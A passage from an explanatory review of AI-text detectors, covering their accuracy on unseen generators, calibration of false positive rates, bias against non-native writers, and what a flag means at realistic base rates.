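Researchers who build their own detectors can easily leave a generator out of training. A stricter test uses generators newer than the training data. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, ran this test on simple classifiers that use 30 measurable properties of a text, such as sentence length, readability and the number of grammatical mistakes. They trained the classifiers on data from two 2025 competitions, PAN CLEF and COLING, then collected 1,049 texts from DeepSeek V3.2, 761 from GPT-5.2 and 228 from Gemini 3 Pro.

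The best classifier trained on the PAN CLEF data missed few of the texts by DeepSeek and Gemini but failed on those by GPT-5.2, even though its training data included text by GPT-4o, an earlier model from the same company. This agrees with the large losses that David found between generations of OpenAI's models. However, the test set contained no human text, so the results do not measure false positives, and a classifier that flagged everything would have had a perfect score.

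The same problem affects the researchers' test of transfer between the two competitions. They report F1 scores, which combine the TPR with the share of flags that are correct. About 64% of the PAN CLEF evaluation texts are machine-written, so flagging every text would give an F1 score of 78.4. The four classifiers trained on the COLING data scored between 78.1 and 82.8 on the PAN CLEF texts, about the same as on the COLING data or slightly better. The researchers suggest that the more varied COLING data may have taught the classifiers something more general, but two of the four scored within half a point of 78.4, so there is little evidence that those two transferred. One classifier trained on the PAN CLEF data had an F1 score of 96.9 on that data and 67.2 on the COLING texts.

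### Three commercial detectors and three frontier models

Most people who use a detector pay for a commercial one. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai that were available in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established authors, split equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. A coding agent chose the authors and copied the passages from archived sources. All the passages date from before 2022, so the writers almost certainly didn't use a chatbot.

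Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the machine texts. Epoch AI showed each model five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style, on a subject the model chose. It then gave the same model a short, plain prompt on the same topic, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. Across 99 authors and three models, this produced 297 imitations and 297 plainly prompted passages.

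Epoch AI removed titles and headings so the detectors could not rely on formatting. GPT-5.5 wrote about one and a half times the requested length, so the researchers shortened its passages. They also removed the last sentences of other passages so that an abrupt ending would not identify any one model.

The test used each product's own verdict at its default setting, which meets the requirement that the threshold be set in advance. Pangram and GPTZero can also label a text "mixed". Epoch AI counted that label as a miss for machine text and would have counted it as a false positive for human text, but neither detector gave it to any human passage.

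| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (3.8%) |
| Plain prompt, missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (0.7%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Imitation, missed | 30 of 297 (10.1%) | 32 of 297 (10.8%) | 53 of 297 (17.8%) |
| Imitations of blogs, missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations of fiction, missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations of scientific writing, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |
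| Imitations by Claude, missed | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| Imitations by GPT-5.5, missed | 5% | 10% | 27% |
| Imitations by Gemini, missed | 20% | 14% | 14% |

The three detectors missed at most 0.7% of the plainly prompted passages. They missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, with 90% intervals from about 8% to 22%. Since each model wrote on the same topic in both conditions, the prompt probably caused the difference. Xia and colleagues saw a similar drop in detection with three human examples in the prompt, whereas the studies that gave a model only one example found a small effect.

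Scientific writing was the hardest category for every detector. In the worst case, Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini. GPT-5.5 was the hardest model for Originality.ai to detect, and Gemini was the hardest for the other two detectors, but these rankings are uncertain because each combination had so few passages. If "mixed" counted as a detection, Pangram would have missed only 6.1% of the imitations and GPTZero 8.8%.

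Originality.ai flagged 19 human passages. Of these, 16 were fiction, about one in ten of the human fiction passages. It also missed the most imitations, so on these texts it had both the highest false positive rate and the lowest true positive rate of the three detectors.

The test covers one way of avoiding detection. Epoch AI did not try paraphrasing tools or editing by hand, and it did not include students or people writing in a second language, whose essays other detectors have flagged more often.

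### Had the vendors trained on these models?

Epoch AI does not say whether the three companies had trained their detectors on text from these models. Outsiders cannot check, because vendors retrain often, can update a product without notice and do not publish their training sets. The name of the GPTZero version in the test includes a date, 11 May 2026, but that does not show which models' texts the company had trained on by then.

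Plainly prompted text is the easiest kind for a vendor to collect, since anyone can request thousands of samples. The near-perfect results also resemble those of the RoBERTa detectors that David compared with Binoculars. Those detectors had trained on the models they faced, and they caught 95% or more of the texts at a 1% FPR. In his transfer experiment, the detectors caught between 85% and 98% of the texts from the model they had trained on, and between 22% and 96% of the texts from other models. It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that the vendors had samples from the three models or from close relatives, because a good detector can sometimes transfer well. The safest reading is that commercial detectors catch plain output from popular current models. How well they work in the first weeks after a model's release remains unknown.

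The imitations are better evidence about unseen generators. Vendors are less likely to have trained on text from a prompt with five passages by a particular author than on text from a plain prompt. Even if every vendor had trained on GPT-5.5's output, its imitations of a particular scientist could be new to their detectors. The loss of 10 to 18 percentage points may therefore roughly measure how much an unfamiliar prompt reduces detector performance when the model is familiar.

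The human passages may not have been new to the detector either. They came from well-known authors whose work was freely available online, and a developer might use such writing as human examples. Pangram says it uses hard-negative mining, meaning it finds the human texts that the detector scores as most machine-like and trains on them. If the training data included some of Epoch AI's passages, or others by the same authors, the false positive rate on unfamiliar writers could be higher than in this test.

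### Does transfer have to cost false positives?

Smirnov argues that a detector cannot generalise to new generators without wrongly flagging a larger share of formal human writing. In the experiments with known training data, detectors usually perform worse on new generators, but the size of the loss varies a great deal. David held the FPR at 1%, and the TPR fell to between 22% and 96%. Baidya and colleagues held the TPR at 95% and needed an FPR of 3% to 34% in the cases above, all of which used questions from the training collection. These results measure the same loss in two ways, since lowering the threshold raises both rates.

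Epoch AI's results would contradict a strict version of Smirnov's claim if the three models were new to the detectors, even though 495 human passages are too few to establish a very low FPR. GPTZero caught 98 of the 99 plainly prompted scientific passages and Pangram caught all of them. Neither flagged any of the 165 human scientific passages, although scientific prose is formal. If the vendors had trained their detectors on these models' text, Smirnov would also expect these results, because his own detector flagged far fewer formal writers when it faced familiar generators.

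The scientific imitations fit his account better. At the vendors' default settings, the difficulty of telling formal human prose from its imitation led Pangram and GPTZero to miss about a quarter of the machine passages, but not to flag any scientist's writing. A lower threshold might have caught more of the machine passages and flagged some scientists' writing, but Epoch AI reports only the default verdicts, so the size of that trade-off is unknown.

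A cleaner test would run detector versions that predate a model's release on that model's text and score formal human writing by little-known authors at the same threshold. Epoch AI recorded which detector versions it used, so researchers could repeat its experiment on a later model if the vendors still offer those versions.

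## Setting and checking the false positive rate

The FPR depends only on how a detector scores human writing, so a university can choose a threshold that keeps the FPR near 1% without knowing which model its students might use. The TPR, however, depends on the generator. In the earlier log-perplexity example, the FPR was the same for every generator, but the TPR was 99.5% for the familiar generator and 0.5% for the unfamiliar one.

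### Calibrating on human texts

Calibration here means choosing the threshold from the scores of texts that people certainly wrote. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, do this with conformal prediction, a general method that Vladimir Vovk and others developed in the 1990s. If α is the highest acceptable FPR, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n human texts from the population that the detector will face, leaving out any text that the detector trained on.
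2. Score each one, with higher scores meaning more machine-like.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. Flag a new text if its score is above the threshold.

Suppose a university has 999 human essays and wants an FPR of at most 1%. It ranks their scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at position 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, which is the tenth-highest score. A new human essay from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The detector flags it only if it lands in the top ten, which has a probability of 1%. This result holds for a finite sample, whatever the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the detector.

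The minimum sample size is 99 texts for an α of 1% and 9,999 for an α of 0.01%. At that size, the threshold is the highest score in the sample. With fewer texts, the position in step 3 falls beyond the end of the list, and the guarantee holds only if the detector flags nothing.

The 1% is an average over all the samples that the university might have drawn. A sample that happens to contain few high-scoring essays makes the threshold too low. There is about a 5% chance that the true FPR is above 1.6% with 999 essays, or above 3% with 99. The 1% is also an average over writers, so the FPR can still differ greatly between students, as Garland's bounds describe.

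Keeping the FPR within the chosen limit depends on new texts coming from the same population as the calibration sample. Zhu and colleagues met this condition by drawing 5,000 human texts for calibration and another 2,500 for testing from the same collection. The measured FPR stayed within the limit for all seven detectors, at limits from 20% down to 0.5%. This is a good check of the procedure, but the essays a teacher receives are not a random sample from the collection used for calibration.

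### Separate thresholds for length and type of text

Calibration controls the FPR, but a badly placed threshold can greatly reduce the TPR. Zhu and colleagues found that longer texts tend to get higher scores. A single threshold has to be high enough for long human texts, so short machine texts fall below it. They therefore grouped the human texts by length and calibrated a threshold for each group. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 0.5% on MAGE and on their own collection, RealDet, which has 847,000 texts written by people and 22 models.

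| Collection | Detector | One threshold | Thresholds by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | Fast-DetectGPT | 43% | 61% |
| MAGE | Binoculars | 29% | 73% |
| RealDet | Fast-DetectGPT | 51% | 69% |
| RealDet | Binoculars | 70% | 84% |

Setting a separate threshold for each range of text lengths also spreads the false positives evenly across the ranges, but it requires more data. At an FPR of 0.5%, every range needs at least 199 human-written texts.

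The detector in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, which has no particular target model, applies the same idea to types of writing. Its designers collected more than 370,000 human texts from before ChatGPT's release in eight categories, including news, medicine, legislation and user reviews. Models such as GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Grok rewrote, expanded or summarised them, and the designers trained a scoring model on both kinds of text. For a new text, the user names a category, and the program calculates a p-value:

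p-value = (1 + number of human texts in the category with a higher score) / (1 + number of human texts in the category)

If 4 of 999 human news articles score higher than the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and a user who accepts an FPR of 1% would flag the article. The designers prove that the FPR approaches the chosen level as the human sample grows. The ranking argument above gives the same result for any sample size, apart from ties. If the user names no category, the program reports the highest of the eight p-values. This is equivalent to using the strictest threshold, so it lowers the TPR.

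On held-out texts from the same collection, the FPR at a nominal 1% was between 0% and 2.7%, depending on the category, and the TPR was between 83% and 99%. The 2.7%, for news, is only weak evidence that the true rate is above 1%. The reported rates are all multiples of 1/150, so it probably means 4 articles out of 150. If the true rate were 1%, a count at least that high would occur about 7% of the time in any one category.

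A harder test used 2,000 human texts and 2,000 GPT-4 texts from RAID. Their content differed from that of the training collection, and some of the GPT-4 texts had been altered or generated with unfamiliar sampling settings.

| Chosen FPR | Measured FPR on RAID | TPR on RAID |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 45% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 78% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 91% |

At the 1% level, the false positive rate held and the true positive rate fell to roughly half its value on familiar data. A calibrated detector should fail this way on text from an unfamiliar generator. At the 10% level, however, the measured false positive rate was 12.7%. With 2,000 texts the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the measured rate is four standard errors above the 10% that the user asked for, and chance is unlikely to explain the excess. RAID's human texts evidently came from a somewhat different population, and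 the error happened to be small at the stricter levels.

### How many texts it takes to check a low rate

Suppose a detector flags none of n independent human texts. Its true FPR may still be above zero, because a detector with a low FPR will often get through a small test without an error. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

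(1 − FPR)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives an FPR of about 3/n

Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test, so their FPR on such writing could be as high as 0.6%. Epoch AI notes that the passages are not fully independent, since each of the 99 authors contributed five. If a detector always gave the same verdict on all five passages by an author, the test would have only 99 independent texts and the upper limit would be 3%. The true limit lies between these values. Originality.ai's 16 false positives on fiction may not be independent either, since they could have come from as few as four authors.

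The next table gives the approximate number of independent human texts needed to show, at 95% confidence, that the FPR is no higher than a given value.

| FPR to be shown | If the detector flags none | If it flags one | If it flags two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Confirming a false positive rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 human-written texts, even if the detector flags none of them. These texts must be different from the ones used to set the threshold, and they must come from the writers whose work the detector will judge. A company can easily collect 30,000 web pages, but few universities have 30,000 essays on comparable tasks by different students.

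### When the population changes

The inequality that limits how much a TPR can change between generators also applies to human writers. The FPR in a new population can exceed the FPR in the calibration population by at most the total variation distance between the two populations' score distributions.

Small shifts in human scores can raise the FPR substantially. Suppose human scores in the calibration sample are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and machine scores have mean 3 and the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 75%. For a group of writers whose scores average 1, the same threshold gives an FPR of 9%. Raising the threshold to 3.33 brings that group's FPR back to 1% but lowers the TPR to 37%.

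Zhu and colleagues saw this effect with Binoculars. When they calibrated it on a single kind of text, such as BBC news or scientific abstracts, its FPR on other collections was higher than when they calibrated it on a varied sample. Variety helps because the sample is more likely to include something like the new text, though it may still contain nothing similar.

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, trained two detectors on Czech journalism, fiction and non-fiction and on GPT-4o's imitations of it. One was a simple classifier based on word frequencies and the other a fine-tuned neural network. Their false positive rates were 1.0% and 0.3% on new texts from the same source, but 80% and 66% on abstracts of theses from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT.

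The neural network wrongly flagged 28% of essays by Czech schoolchildren, compared with 48% of essays by foreign learners. The children's files contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but were absent from the training data. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the false positive rate on the children's essays rose to 58%, so the difference between native and non-native writers had come from how the files were prepared.

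Human editing alone can change a detector's FPR on the same documents. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 open detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers, each in its original form and after professional human editing. Jeong works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents. Editing raised the FPR of Fast-DetectGPT by five or six percentage points and lowered that of MAGE's classifier by nine to thirteen. A threshold that suits unedited drafts may therefore produce more or fewer false positives than intended on edited ones, depending on the detector.

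Park and colleagues also report FPRs on the documents from 2018 to 2022, ranging from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on token ranks. These figures are a poor measure of how good the detectors are, because the researchers converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without calibrating any detector. Choosing each threshold from a sample of the same documents would have brought each FPR to about 1%, with an unknown loss of TPR.

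How a detector's scores are converted into decisions can affect its false positive rate as much as who wrote the text. OpenAI released RoBERTa detectors trained on GPT-2's output in 2019, and three groups have since run one on human text with a cut-off of 0.5. It flagged 93% of Park and colleagues' documents, 95% of the passages in an audit from the University of Chicago, and 1.7% of the Reddit posts collected by Chambers and Kelley (2026) in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. Manuscripts differ from Reddit posts, but a gap this large may also reflect differences in how the groups prepared the texts or read the classifier's output. The false positive rate depends on the whole procedure, so users should calibrate the detector exactly as they will run it.

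For a university, the best calibration sample may be its own archive of essays from before November 2022, if the assignments have not changed much. Isley and colleagues used old applications to check the FPR on admissions essays. The archive becomes less representative of current writing each year, as students read more machine-written prose and may pick up its habits. Collecting new writing that is certainly human requires supervision, and people may write differently in an exam room than at home. The calibration also becomes invalid whenever the vendor updates the detector.

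### Essays by second-language writers

The best-known example of a population shift comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The paper tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The average FPR was 61.3%, compared with about 5% on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Of the TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

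Liang and colleagues attributed the difference to perplexity. The essays that all seven detectors flagged were more predictable to a language model than the others, as one would expect from writers with a smaller vocabulary. To test this explanation, they had ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary. Enriching the TOEFL essays lowered the average FPR to 11.6%, and simplifying the American essays raised the share flagged from 5% to 57%. A later account of the work, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), adds that the same detectors were easy to evade. Asking ChatGPT to rewrite its own admissions essays in literary language cut the detection rate from as much as 100% to at most 13%.

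These results are still good evidence that a detector with a low FPR on one group can have a very high FPR on another, but they are poor evidence about the detectors on sale today. The two groups also differed in age and had different tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of native language.

In a later study, Jiang and colleagues built the detectors mentioned earlier, which worked almost perfectly on one exam, the Graduate Record Examination for postgraduate applicants. According to Schnell, those detectors also showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers. Schnell points out that this does not contradict Liang and colleagues, who tested general-purpose detectors on writing those detectors may never have been exposed to. Jiang and colleagues had sampled the population their detectors would judge, as calibration requires.

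Al Ali and colleagues ran a current commercial detector, Plagramme, on the original essays, using a non-public version that the company gave them access to. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is an improvement on 61.3%, but 21 false accusations among 91 students would still be unacceptable in a university. A vendor could also have trained its detector on these essays since 2023, in which case the rate would be higher for students whose essays it had not seen.

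The gap disappeared in Czech, where Plagramme flagged 2% of 100 essays by foreign learners and 1% of 100 essays by native-speaking children. The learners' essays were also less predictable to a language model than the children's, the reverse of the English result. Al Ali and colleagues explain that second-language writers' small vocabulary makes their text more predictable, while their grammatical mistakes make it less so. Czech has more complex word endings than English, so learners make more mistakes. But Plagramme's scores on the TOEFL essays had almost no correlation with predictability, so the 23.1% must have some other cause.

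Newer comparisons still find that detectors flag essays by English learners more often. Stowe and colleagues found this in a test of sixteen systems, according to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper about Russian texts. That paper suggests that part of such gaps may come from the conditions in which a group usually writes. Learners write many essays under tight rules about form and length, and rule-bound writing looks more machine-like whoever produces it. If that is right, calibrating by task would remove some of the unfairness without classifying students by native language.

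The evidence for other groups is thinner. Chambers and Kelley compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums. The old GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% from the general ones. After they cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and forum membership is only a rough guide to who is autistic. *BAID* (2025), a collection of tests for bias in detectors, covers characteristics including race, gender, disability, age, dialect, formality and political views. Each group needs its own sample of human texts. By the table above, showing an FPR below 1% for ten groups takes at least 3,000 texts, and more if the detector flags any of them.

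Vendors' figures need the same scrutiny. Turnitin responded to the 2023 study by reporting that its false positives differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. Chambers and Kelley repeated this claim but did not test Turnitin's product. Outsiders could easily check it if they were able to run the detector on a few thousand essays written under supervision.

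### Fixing the false positive rate first

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is a broader audit of commercial products. It tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and one of OpenAI's old RoBERTa classifiers. The human text was 1,992 passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage.

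At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. By the rule above, Pangram's FPR on similar writing could still be as high as 0.15%. The next table shows the errors by type of passage. For each type, the auditors used the threshold with the largest gap between TPR and FPR.

| Type of passage | Average words | Pangram FPR | Originality.ai FPR | GPTZero FPR |
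|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| News articles | 460 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Short texts produced the most false positives. Among about 160 passages of fewer than 50 words, the FPR reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, both on restaurant reviews. Neither detector flagged any of the very short news passages, but there seem to have been only nine, so the true FPR could plausibly be as high as 28%.

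The figures in the table are probably somewhat optimistic, because the auditors, like Yang and colleagues, chose the thresholds on the test texts. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A vendor may also have trained on some of the human passages, which came from well-known public collections.

Jabarian and Imas object to comparing detectors at the same numerical threshold, because each company scores text on its own scale. They propose that the user set a cap on the FPR, adjust every detector to meet it, and compare how much machine text each one misses. This applies Neyman and Pearson's approach to commercial software. The table shows the range of miss rates across the four models.

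| Cap on the FPR | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0–2.1% | 7–51% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.05–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% |

GPTZero's detection rate fell from 100% to at most 2.9% because no threshold could separate some human passages from the machine texts. Its FPR was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so about 14 human passages must have scored close to 1, along with nearly all of the machine texts. An FPR cap of 1% permits all 14 errors, but a cap of 0.5% can be met only by flagging nothing, so users can't choose a stricter setting that still detects machine text.

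This collection is too small to check the 0.01% cap. A single false positive among its 1,992 passages gives a rate of 0.05%, the same rate Pangram and Originality.ai showed under that cap.

A cap on the false positive rate also holds only for the mixture of texts used to set it. Novel excerpts make up half of the Chicago passages and produced few false positives, so a detector could meet a 1% cap overall and exceed it on product reviews. The audit also did not separate native from non-native writers. There, Originality.ai flagged at most 0.3% of the novel excerpts, all from books published before 2000, but it flagged about 10% of the more recent fiction in Epoch AI's test. The two tests used different authors, detector versions and thresholds, so neither result alone would give a good estimate of the false positive rate on a third set of stories.

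## What a flag means at real base rates

A teacher with a flagged essay needs to know what share of flagged texts a machine wrote. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), which differs from both the FPR and the TPR. It depends on the base rate, the share of all screened texts that a machine wrote.

### From error rates to a PPV

Suppose a model wrote 1% of 10,000 essays, and a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.6%, the upper limit for Pangram and GPTZero if Epoch AI's human passages were independent. The detector flags 90 of the 100 machine essays and about 59 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 90 of the 149 flags are correct, so the PPV is about 60%. In general,

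PPV = (base rate × TPR) / (base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

The table keeps the TPR at 90% and changes the other two quantities.

| FPR | PPV if 1% of texts are machine-written | PPV if 10% are | PPV if 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 67% | 95% |
| 1% | 48% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.6% | 60% | 94% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

By the same formula, a flag multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the text by TPR/FPR. At a 1% base rate, the odds before the flag are 1 to 99. For a PPV of 99%, the odds after the flag must be 99 to 1, so the TPR must be 99 × 99 = 9,801 times the FPR. Even a detector that caught every machine-written text would need an FPR of about 0.01%, and confirming a rate that low takes about 30,000 human texts with no false flags. If half of the texts are machine-written, a TPR 99 times the FPR is enough for the same PPV.

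### Why "98% AI" is not a PPV

According to Schnell, a displayed "98% AI" could be a model's raw score rescaled to look like a probability, a percentile within some reference collection, a share of sentences, or a measure of similarity. None of these takes into account how common machine-written essays are in the student's class.

Even a well-calibrated probability is correct only for the base rate at which the vendor calibrated it. If half of the vendor's calibration texts were machine-written, a score of 98% is 49 times as likely for a machine-written text as for a human-written one. In a class where 1% of essays are machine-written, the odds that an essay with this score is machine-written are 49 to 99, a probability of 33%.

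A PPV is also an average over all flagged texts, so it overstates the evidence against a text that barely crossed the threshold. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, human texts average 0, machine texts average 3, and a threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 75%. At a 10% base rate the PPV is 89%. But a score of 2.33 is only 12 times as likely for a machine text as for a human one, so a text with that score has a 57% probability of being machine-generated.

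Teachers usually want to know whether a student broke a rule, which is a different question from whether a machine wrote some of the words. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) proposes that detectors report the probability of a violation, along with the assumed base rate and any missing evidence. In one of its examples, the probability of prohibited drafting is 0.38, with a warning that calibration is weak for reviews of under 300 words.

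### When nobody knows the generator

The TPR in the formula is an average over the generators people in the population use, weighted by how often they use them. Suppose a detector catches 98% of text from familiar generators and 20% from unfamiliar ones. If nine in ten machine essays come from familiar generators, the TPR is about 90%. If only four in ten do, it is about 51%. A university can't observe this mix, so it doesn't know its detector's TPR.

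The next table shows the effect on both verdicts, with an FPR of 0.6%.

| Base rate | TPR | Flagged texts that are machine-written (PPV) | Unflagged texts that are machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 60% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 46% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 94% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 90% | 99.3% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 98.8% | 33% |

An unfamiliar generator makes flags less trustworthy when machine text is rare. When machine text is common, flags are still reliable, but the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that a person wrote the text. If half of all essays are machine-written and the detector catches half of those (a TPR of 50%), a third of the unflagged essays are machine-written.

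Halving the TPR has the same effect on the PPV as doubling the FPR. In the experiments described earlier, the TPR of a detector trained on GPT-3.5 fell by a factor of about four, from 97% to 22%, on a newer OpenAI model. The FPR of a simple Czech detector rose from 1% to 80% when the kind of human text changed. An unfamiliar writer can therefore add more uncertainty to a flag on an essay than an unfamiliar generator.

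### Working back from the share of flagged texts

To calculate a PPV, a university needs the base rate, and its own flags can help to estimate it. The share of texts that a detector flags combines true and false flags, so

flagged share = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Solving for the base rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

base rate = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

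Suppose a detector with an FPR of 0.5% flags 5% of essays. The estimated base rate is 4.8% if its TPR is 95%, but 9.1% if its TPR is 50%. When the generator is unknown, the TPR is also unknown, so the same flag rate can be consistent with either estimate.

The PPV is much less uncertain in this case. The number of false flags cannot exceed the FPR times the number of texts, so

PPV ≥ 1 − FPR / flagged share

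If a detector with an FPR of 0.5% flags 5% of essays, at least 90% of the flags are correct, whichever generators the students used. A university that has screened a large batch of essays can calculate this minimum without knowing the TPR, but it needs the right FPR for its own students. If the FPR were 2.5%, the minimum would fall to 50%.

According to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023), Turnitin processed 38.5 million submissions in the six weeks after launching its detector. The detector rated 3.5% of them as more than 80% AI-written and just under a tenth as at least 20% AI-written. Turnitin claimed an FPR of 1% at the time. If that figure applies to the 20% cut-off, about nine in ten of the flags were correct. If the FPR was really 5%, we can only be sure that about half were.

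### Recent estimates for students, researchers and the web

The best recent figures for student work come from Isley and colleagues' study of admissions essays. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 22% of applicants in 2023, 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. In 2025 it flagged 29.4% of individual essays. If its false positive rate was still at most 0.3%, as it was before ChatGPT, at least 99% of those flags were correct. The share of essays that AI wrote is less certain, because Isley and colleagues could not measure how many AI-written essays GPTZero missed. That share would be about 32% if GPTZero caught 90% of AI-written essays, and about 59% if it caught 50%.

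These applicants wrote unsupervised, with much at stake. Isley and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of college applicants reported using AI to help with their personal essays, and a fifth of those said it had produced a final draft. The survey covers a different population and relies on honest answers. Researchers also underreport their use. According to Radvand and colleagues, 36% of abstracts in 7,177 submitted manuscripts contained some AI-generated text, but only 9% of papers disclosed it.

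Estimates of the share of machine-generated text in research papers depend on the method. In October 2025 the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science, citing the amount of machine-generated content. To check that reasoning, Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied two methods, Pangram and the Alpha estimator, to titles and abstracts. The Alpha estimator uses the frequency of certain adjectives to estimate the share of machine text in a whole collection, without judging individual papers.

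On computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, Pangram had no false positives, but Alpha attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to language models. Elazar and Antoniak used these rates as the false positive rates in the Rogan–Gladen correction. For 2025, the corrected Alpha estimates were 28.2% of review papers and 18.9% of other papers, while Pangram flagged 43.3% and 23.3%, respectively. The researchers could not measure how many recent machine-written papers either method missed. Both methods found a higher share among review papers, but the researchers estimate that there are almost six times as many machine-generated papers among the others, because those are far more numerous.

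In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a classifier on 2021 reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR and on reviews that DeepSeek Reasoner wrote from a fixed prompt. It flagged 2 of 1,937 ICLR reviews from 2022, 7% of those from 2024 and 20% of those from 2025. The low rate in 2022 suggests that nearly all of the 2025 flags were correct. However, all the machine-written reviews in the training data came from one generator, so the classifier's true positive rate on reviews by ChatGPT or Gemini is unknown. If it caught only half of the machine-written reviews in 2025, they made up about 40% of that year's reviews.

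*Sem-Detect* (2026) compared its own detector with Pangram's EditLens on reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. EditLens classified 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, 32% as human text refined by a model, and 44% as human. Sem-Detect classified 5%, 61% and 34%, respectively. Both found some AI involvement in more than half of the reviews, but for a conference that prohibits only fully generated reviews, their estimates of the base rate differ by a factor of almost five.

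Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of public web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Their sample contains 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots taken since January 2019. They ran two detectors, Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on the English ones, and fitted a statistical model that estimates the base rate together with each detector's error rates. The evidence on false positives comes from older snapshots, taken before language models were common, and the evidence on misses comes from labelled texts.

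The narrow 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% depends on a TPR measured on labelled texts, so the true share could be higher if the web contains many generators that those texts do not represent. The base rate also varies within the web. It was 11.6% on pages from the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and large institutions, and 27.5% on pages from the least connected ones, which include small businesses and personal sites. The same flag is therefore stronger evidence of machine generation on a little-known shop's page than on an encyclopedia's.

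### When suspicion comes before the flag

A teacher who checks only essays that already look suspicious has a higher base rate than one who checks everything. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) ran Pangram on 58 ICLR 2026 reviews that the papers' authors had accused of being AI-generated. Pangram labelled 86% of them fully AI-generated, compared with the 24% that EditLens found in the sample of all reviews. This suggests that the accused reviews were more likely than average to be AI-generated, but nobody knows who wrote them, and the accusers may have noticed the same features that Pangram responds to.

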